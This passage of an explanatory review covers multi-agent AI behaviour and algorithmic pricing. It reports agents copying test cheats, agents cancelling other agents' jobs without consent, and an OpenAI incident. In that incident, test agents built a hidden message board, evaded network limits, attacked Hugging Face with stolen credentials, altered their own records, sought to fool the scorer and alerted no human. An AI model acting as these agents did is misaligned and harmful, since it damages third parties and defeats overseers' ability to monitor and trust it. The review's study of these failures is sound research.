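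Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated, so being in a team had little to do with the early cheating.

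Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a more controlled version, Vaid wrote the record in advance and varied only the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

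Vaid suggests two reasons. The label "accepted" may work as permission, and the cheat also shows agents a method that passes where every honest attempt fails. There is evidence for both. When Vaid told agents, in one added line, that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated.

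Vaid interprets the results as social influence, like that among people who see others break a rule and get away with it. But much of the effect seems to come from seeing an accepted solution, regardless of who wrote it. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. That fell to 18 when an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

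Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one permanent cheater and 64 honest agents in each network and left all submissions unlabelled. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

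The habit of cheating did not last long outside the conversation in which an agent picked it up. When agents were given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. These results are what one would expect if the cheating depended on the agents' context, since their weights never changed.

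The percentages come from experiments in which only cheating could pass the tests, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They are therefore good evidence that exposure increases cheating, but little evidence of how often cheating would start in ordinary work.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also do harm without any agent breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home, the average cost was at least $1,445.

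The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated most versions of the experiment about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

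Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer in a team wrote one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. They were also less likely to fix the problem if they did. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

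That analysis is limited because a language model labelled the behaviour from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation. Experiments that changed who was responsible provide stronger evidence. The table shows how much each change to the team raised the average share of sepsis cases caught.

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
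|---|---|
| A group chat for all members | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A safety document, written by the manager before dividing up the work | 15 |
| One programmer as safety lead, free to change any file | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead together | 32 |

The only approach that worked reliably across models was to give one agent both responsibility for the safety of the whole system and the authority to go with it. Having agents review one another's work was not enough, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety was not enough either.

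The explanation fits the other tasks less well. In the second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest here at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams again checked less, but this consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. When agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and most other models had smaller ones.

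Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier work had found that teams did worse, so their results do not show how common the problem is. However, the results show that a developer cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of the same model working alone, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

### One agent for each person

The programmers in that study worked on the same project, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent acts for a different person, and all of them draw on one limited resource. The researchers compared this arrangement with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and normally ran each scenario 20 times under each arrangement. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

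| Setting | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent each, able to send messages (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Programmers sharing the equipment that tests their code | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Urgent patients seeking places in a full clinic calendar | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |

In the remaining setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

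When agents shared a computing budget, many in large teams never did anything. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using the GPT-5.6 models or Qwen, a Chinese model, cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so scoring the agents on the group's total output would have rewarded it.

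The personal assistants often failed because of timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message reached its context. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were just run again. Letting only one lead agent check out did hardly better than a rerun. Putting one agent in charge therefore doesn't always help, although it did with the sepsis program and the shared computing budget.

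The comparison with a coordinator changes two things at once, because a coordinator serves everyone and has all the information in one place. But missing information was not the only problem. In the clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had every relevant fact for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 failed to book properly. Messaging did not necessarily help either. Opus 5 teams whose agents could read shared patient notes but not message one another succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for teams whose agents could message one another.

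With firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on everything they heard, the clinic teams did better than the coordinator, reaching 95% with Opus 5. But the coordinator did not have those extra instructions. The result suggests that much of the failure was avoidable, at least where somebody could instruct every agent. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to do so when the agents belong to different people.

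### Groups of different models

Most of this research used copies of a single model. The agents in Anthropic's study were all Claude models, and each team in Srinivasan and colleagues' study ran on one model. The agents' similarity probably explains the identical branch names and the flooded job queue. It matters less for prices, since Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the firms used different pricing agents, and the Arena cartels included models from different companies. Sol undercut its cartel partners by one cent, which suggests that a mixed cartel can be fragile, but one game is not enough to tell whether mixed cartels break down more often than cartels of identical models.

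Models differ in how easily they copy a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Not all of its developer's models are this resistant. Vaid cites another 2026 study, *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems*, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

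Vaid's results suggest that whether one reliably honest model could keep a mixed team honest would depend on where it spoke up. Chat warnings sharply reduced cheating when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. But when an honest agent reported the faulty test only in a note beside its own code, and the same record contained an accepted cheat, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note.

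## Algorithms at work in real markets

Field evidence is scarce because researchers who study a real market cannot rerun the past with one instruction changed or force a seller to cut its price. Often they don't know which sellers use an algorithm. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, knew of only one earlier field study of collusion by learning algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), examined petrol stations in Germany.

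### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time so that drivers can compare prices. The same data let pricing programs track rival stations' prices. Such programs became widely available in 2017. Their suppliers say the software trains on past prices, sales and costs, keeps learning from new results, and runs without human intervention at most stations that use it.

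No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from prices. In their January 2021 draft, they tracked how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. One sudden change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

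The version accepted for publication used different measures. It dropped the size of price changes and added reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather, according to a summary with the same title by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023). The share of adopters fell to about 20%. The method probably picks out many real adopters, since the changes cluster around the time the software arrived, but the list clearly depends on which measures are used.

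Adoption isn't random either. A station that buys new software may also have an ambitious manager or be losing customers, and both could affect its margin (the retail price minus the wholesale price). Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology, and its decision is unlikely to depend on who manages one station.

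This approach would fail if brands that backed the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time. As a check, the researchers used local broadband quality instead, because the software needs a fast connection. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger. The table gives the main results from the 2021 draft.

| Situation | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | No statistically significant change |
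| Adopter with competitors in its postcode | Up 0.9 cents a litre |
| Two-station market, one adopter | No change |
| Two-station market, two adopters | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition, and only where all the competitors used it. Better predictions of demand or wholesale prices could also raise margins, but they should help a station with no competitors too. Stations without competitors gained nothing measurable from the software, and their highest prices fell. When only one of two competing stations adopted it, that station gained nothing measurable either.

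The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Hammond and colleagues quote 28% for two-station markets from a 2020 version of the study, and say the results strongly suggest that the algorithms learned to collude. Clark and Ershov's summary gives almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, while MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gives 30%. The published article's abstract gives no figure but reports the same pattern, with margins rising in these small markets only if every station adopts.

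Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs were slowly learning not to compete, as programs did in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. The delay could also have arisen because station owners needed time to trust the software or because the supplier changed it. The data end in December 2018, about eighteen months after most adoptions, so in a typical market the researchers could observe only about six months of higher margins.

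Stations also reacted to each other differently once both had adopted pricing algorithms. Each was more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive of the two became less likely to undercut the other. If a rival matches every cut immediately, undercutting wins hardly any customers, and a program could learn not to try it. This is weaker evidence of coordination than the response to a forced price cut in a simulation, because a station that competes hard will also match its rival's cuts.

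The researchers never saw the algorithms, so they could not tell how a program chose its prices or whether two neighbouring stations used the same one. According to the economist Joseph Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from a single company, a2i Systems. If neighbours shared a supplier, the higher margins might have come from the supplier's design rather than from two programs learning separately. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

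Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found that only a handful of Swedish stations used AI. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is consistent with the German results, because most of these stations presumably competed with stations that priced in other ways, and in Germany a lone adopter did not gain either.

Friberg also found that most Swedish chains use programs that follow fixed rules and do not learn. In two-station markets, algorithms seem to respond to price cuts faster than people do. This complicates the German study, because quick matching can come from a fixed rule and is not by itself a sign that a program has learned to collude.

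### One supplier for competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which sets out the government's case and its settlement with the company, the software drew on private records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewals and expected occupancy. The newest product used three models, one to predict whether a prospective tenant would apply for a flat and two to predict whether a current tenant would renew. The software used these predictions to estimate supply and demand at each building, then calculated a rent from that estimate. The Department also alleged that rules called guardrails overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up.

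Building managers could accept or review the recommended rents, and reportedly accepted them 80–90% of the time. Like the shop managers described earlier, each had a say in prices but saw only one side of the market.

The software's effect on competition depends on how it estimated demand. A landlord who raises rent alone loses more tenants than one whose neighbours raise rents too, because the tenants can move to a cheaper building nearby. Software that estimated the losses from a lone increase would help each landlord compete, while software that estimated the losses from a joint increase would in effect set rents for a cartel. The same difference separated competitive from monopoly prices in the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated. Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear which estimate RealPage used.

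The researchers used conference surveys, press releases and social media to piece together which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of that period, about a quarter of the buildings used such software. RealPage's product and its main rival, Lease Rent Options (LRO), had similar market shares until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, so the researchers could compare landlords who shared a supplier with landlords who did not.

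During the recession of 2008–10, buildings that used the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than comparable buildings. In the recovery of 2014–16, they had higher rents and more empty flats. Coordination would not produce lower rents in a recession, so the software must have helped landlords respond to the market.

But responsiveness alone cannot explain why, in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. If the software only made rents more responsive, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction as more buildings adopted it. Neighbours who used the other product made no measurable difference. Still, users of the same product might have faced similar cost increases, which would raise both rents and the number of empty flats.

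Calder-Wang and Kim built a statistical model of how renters in ten cities choose a home. The model predicts landlords' mark-ups over cost under two alternative assumptions, that each landlord maximises its own profit or that all users of the same pricing software maximise their combined profit. Subtracting each predicted mark-up from the actual rent leaves an implied cost. If the assumption is right, unexplained changes in that cost should be unrelated to market conditions that affect mark-ups but not costs.

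Before the acquisition, the data fitted better with the assumption that users of the same product maximised their combined profit. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. The test was inconclusive for the merged company, perhaps because RealPage kept running the two products separately.

Calder-Wang and Kim put the extra mark-up at $25 a month per flat in 2019. For the 4.2 million flats they say the software covers, this comes to about $1.26 billion a year, though they give a figure of about $1.5 billion. Their test shows only which of two assumptions fits better, and its result depends on the model of renters being roughly right. They say that they did not detect any act of coordination and cannot explain how it would arise.

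### How the RealPage cases ended

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. It announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday.

Under the settlement, RealPage's software generally may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. Its existing models may not distinguish between locations within a state. RealPage must not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for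 three years.

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice proposed a similar settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats. The Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) shows that claims against other defendants were still open. In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlements therefore don't establish what the software did to rents.

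### Why a shared supplier is a different mechanism

Programs that learn separately can reach high prices only through their effects on each other, but a shared supplier could write software that maximises its customers' combined profit. If landlords used it, rents could rise as soon as they followed its recommendations, because no program would first have to learn how another reacts.

A landlord could still reject a recommendation and undercut the others, so a shared program depends on users following its recommendations. They may do so for ordinary reasons, such as trusting the software's forecasts or finding it tedious to check hundreds of rents a day. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the judge in the renters' case cited the lack of any way to enforce the alleged scheme, and the fact that landlords had not fully handed over pricing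 to the software, among the reasons for not treating the case as straightforward price-fixing.

RealPage is also a doubtful example of behaviour that nobody intended. The Justice Department alleged that the company and the landlords knew the software was designed to align rents. If so, the algorithm carried out a human plan. Even if the higher rents were an unintended side effect of pooling data, RealPage could have found the effect by examining its own product. A seller of petrol-pricing software could not do that if neighbouring stations used different programs.

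The settlement restricts private data and product features, which is possible because one company controls both, but it leaves landlords' software free to use public information. A similar rule would do little at German petrol stations, where every price is public and a program can follow its rivals' prices without private data.

Shared software can also help buyers at a seller's expense. Advertisers often bid for space on web pages through an intermediary, and rival advertisers may use the same one. Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti, cited in Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, found that common intermediaries reduced the prices advertisers paid, so the platform earned less.

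Online shops are a third case. Many use repricers, programs that set a price by applying a fixed rule to a rival's price. Calder-Wang and Kim cite studies by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) and by Leon Musolff (2022) that both found repricers can raise prices. These programs typically neither learn nor share a plan, but a shop has little reason to cut its price if a rival's program will match the cut within minutes. The studies are good evidence that automation can soften competition, but little evidence of what learning programs do.

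### The crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders can also produce a joint outcome that does not benefit them as a group. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell by a further 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American securities and futures markets, reconstructed the crash in a joint staff report that September.

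At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast that meant selling. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

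High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and try not to hold much for long, were among the first buyers. By 2:41 they were selling too. As trading volume rose, the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings because they were largely passing contracts back and forth. High volume usually means that there are plenty of willing buyers. Here it did not, but the fund's program had no rule for distinguishing the two cases.

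At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The trouble lasted longer in individual shares, because many automated traders had withdrawn from the market. By 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had gone through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments before.

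None of these programs needed to learn or cooperate. A rule for selling in proportion to volume is reasonable when one trader uses it in a calm market, and so is a rule for getting rid of unwanted contracts quickly, but together the two rules formed a feedback loop.

The Chicago exchange disputed this account, objecting that the fund's order made up less than 9% of E-mini trading while it was being filled. It considered the order a legitimate attempt to reduce risk. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year, but his plea did not establish how much his orders affected the market that day.

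In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual trades and found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. A test of the traders' programs on a normal day would therefore have shown the same behaviour without the crash.

### Other explanations for high prices

Investigators of the 2010 crash had a precise record of who traded with whom. Researchers studying petrol and rents have to judge from the prices themselves whether an algorithm raised them, which is difficult because high prices have many innocent causes.

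Calder-Wang and Kim treat higher rents with more empty flats as a possible sign of coordination, but it can also make sense for a landlord acting alone to keep a flat empty for the chance of a higher rent next month. An article from PYMNTS makes this argument, using a model by the economist Luke Froeb, the mathematician Steven Tschantz and the legal scholar Daniel Sokol. It also argues that nearly full buildings cannot take many tenants from one another, so their landlords would gain little from coordinating, which might explain why the estimated $25 is so small. However, waiting for a higher rent does not easily explain why only neighbours with the same software seem to matter.

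Sharing information can also change rents without any coordination. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that landlords who know more about demand may set different rents even when each maximises only its own profit. This effect could be hard to separate from collusion, because the same software pools the data and recommends the rent.

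It is easy to read too much into margins, as a recent German case shows. DICE, an economics institute in Düsseldorf, and the research institute ZEW compared margins at about 15,000 petrol stations in the two weeks before and after new rules on fuel prices took effect on 1 April 2026. Margins rose by about six cents a litre (DICE, 2026), nearly twice the increase that Assad and colleagues found when both stations in a market adopted pricing software. Two weeks is a short time in a volatile oil market, so the rules may not account for the whole increase. But someone who saw only the margins, and knew that many stations used algorithms, could easily have blamed the software.

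Access to the programs would settle some of these questions. An investigator could check, for example, whether rent software uses the demand facing one building or the demand facing all its customers together. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that tests like theirs could help authorities decide when to insist on such access. The proposed settlement with Willow Bridge already requires the company to let the Justice Department inspect the code of its own pricing software.

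## The agents that found each other in OpenAI's training and tests

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel nobody had given them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI kept the agents' messages, their actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, so the record is much fuller than for petrol prices or rents, where researchers have to work out from the outside what the software did.

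Two reports from August 2026 describe what happened. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the spring onwards and how staff responded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on the week of 7–13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models.

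The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent ran in its own closed environment, but all of them could install software from one shared store. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. During the incident, agents evaded network restrictions, broke into systems at both companies and altered some of their own records.

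### How a note became a message board

The first messages date from training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed. While spending a long time looking for another way to get them, it left a file in the shared store. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database guessed that another agent might have it and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and started adding their own.

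OpenAI erased this board on 6 July, when it replaced the store after an outage. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again. Late that evening, one agent started the board that most of them ended up using. It had noticed signs of other agents in the store and had concluded, after seven hours, that its task was impossible. It posted a request for ideas. One newcomer to the board wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

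The agent that started the board did not realise it had done so, and thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. This was partly right, since other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier.

Within hours the agents had worked out what answers the test expected. But a published paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, so instead of submitting them, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the scorer would have accepted their answers without it.

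This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping the others. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

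The attack faded early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at the same time for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. By then the agents had downloaded four of its private code repositories but had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Division of labour and rules

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived and became its coordinator. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and those agents often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. When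 the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents took over as the main organisers and assigned the rest to "lanes".

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment and files. An agent could own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up what the group had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file from its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

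Other agents followed the rules in form only. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and took their silence as consent. Agents also overwrote each other's work and complained about it.

Agents seem to have invented some conventions more than once. One agent created the first personal mailbox on 9 July, but it never received a message. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first, created a mailbox because the main board had become too crowded, and the idea spread. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who wrote them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

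All this organisation may not have been very productive. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that no single agent could have, but they can't say how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents. One agent predicted, on very little evidence, when the next wave of computer resets would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave did not come at that time.

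### Agents that risked their own tasks

Many of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and ask them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs this way. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. Another agent agreed to go ahead when its peers urged it to, though it still had a very large budget. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

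That remark suggests the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. Not every agent was willing. The one that first proposed a certain kind of experiment removed its own version shortly before finishing because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

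Even so, self-interest explains this behaviour less well than it explains high prices. Two sellers earn more when both charge a high price, but many agents on the board shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks. The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, and agents rarely made explicit offers to exchange help for help.

Shared weights may explain this behaviour. When training rewards a copy that both left notes and used other agents' notes, it strengthens both habits in every later copy, even if only using others' notes helped that copy succeed. Neither report tests this explanation.

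### What the agents thought they were doing

The agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and some called it unethical. For ethical reasons, one agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked accepted the veto, although the group was in the middle of a much more serious intrusion.

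Such scruples seldom changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% took part. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied a cheat they had seen succeed, which suggests that the peers' participation may have mattered a good deal.

None of the agents alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered it. According to the AI model that analysed the transcripts, some agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of programmers, except that here the group was also the source of the problem.

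### Why the agents began to coordinate

OpenAI attributes the coordination to several causes, starting with tasks that agents could not complete. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test's designers estimate that the intended flaw is no use in 30–40% of cases. Neither they nor OpenAI meant to create impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited.

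Long runs gave agents more time to find one another. OpenAI let some of them reason far more than its products allow, and agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board. But agents with impossible tasks are also likely to run longer, so these figures do not separate the effect of difficulty from that of time.

An agent also needs some sign that others exist. OpenAI found that during training, agents sometimes wrote notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to see whether the system worked. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not the only ones there. Unlike the agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' shared-store experiment, these agents clearly knew about the others.

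The agents' readiness to cooperate probably came from ordinary training. OpenAI trains its models to split large jobs among helper agents, which exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. It believes the models carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. This would explain why new agents joined in so quickly and treated assignments from agents they didn't know as instructions. This is OpenAI's interpretation, and the outside investigators did not examine the training.

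Training also rewarded agents for getting results in ways OpenAI had not intended. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from the research model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one run, attempts to explore off-limits systems had also increased.

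The review found that agents sent unauthorised messages at a fairly constant rate over one training run, but the more serious kind, such as those passing on data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Someone tracking only the total would have missed this rise. It is consistent with reward strengthening the habit, but training also made the model more capable, and a more capable model might find more useful things to share.

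The reappearance of the board in July raises the same difficulty. Training may have built the habit into the research model's weights, since the model trained while the first board existed and its agents built a new one within days of losing the old. But the July agents also had impossible tasks and a shared store, like the May agents, so they could have come up with the idea again. Running the same test on a version of the model from before May would help to distinguish the two explanations.

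The agents' weights did not change during the July test, so everything the agents built that week, including mailboxes and vetoes, must have depended on what they read on the board and elsewhere.

### The warnings and what people did

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the coordination before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
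| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy use put the store out of action, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI replaced the store and fixed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | The replacement store was running | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
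| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours |
| 20–21 July | Stolen credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI informed Hugging Face, then announced the incident publicly |

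Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests. The advice of 27 June looks like the clearest missed opportunity, because the responders already knew about the message board and the attack was still two weeks away. The context may have misled them, since a hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking and an alert from one can easily look routine. But the test was not supposed to produce cooperation between separate runs.

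After the outage in early July, OpenAI dealt with the weaknesses in the store and reported the main one to the software's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. The tests therefore resumed with a repaired store and the same model. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. When it published its report in August, it was still drawing up rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour and who can stop a run.

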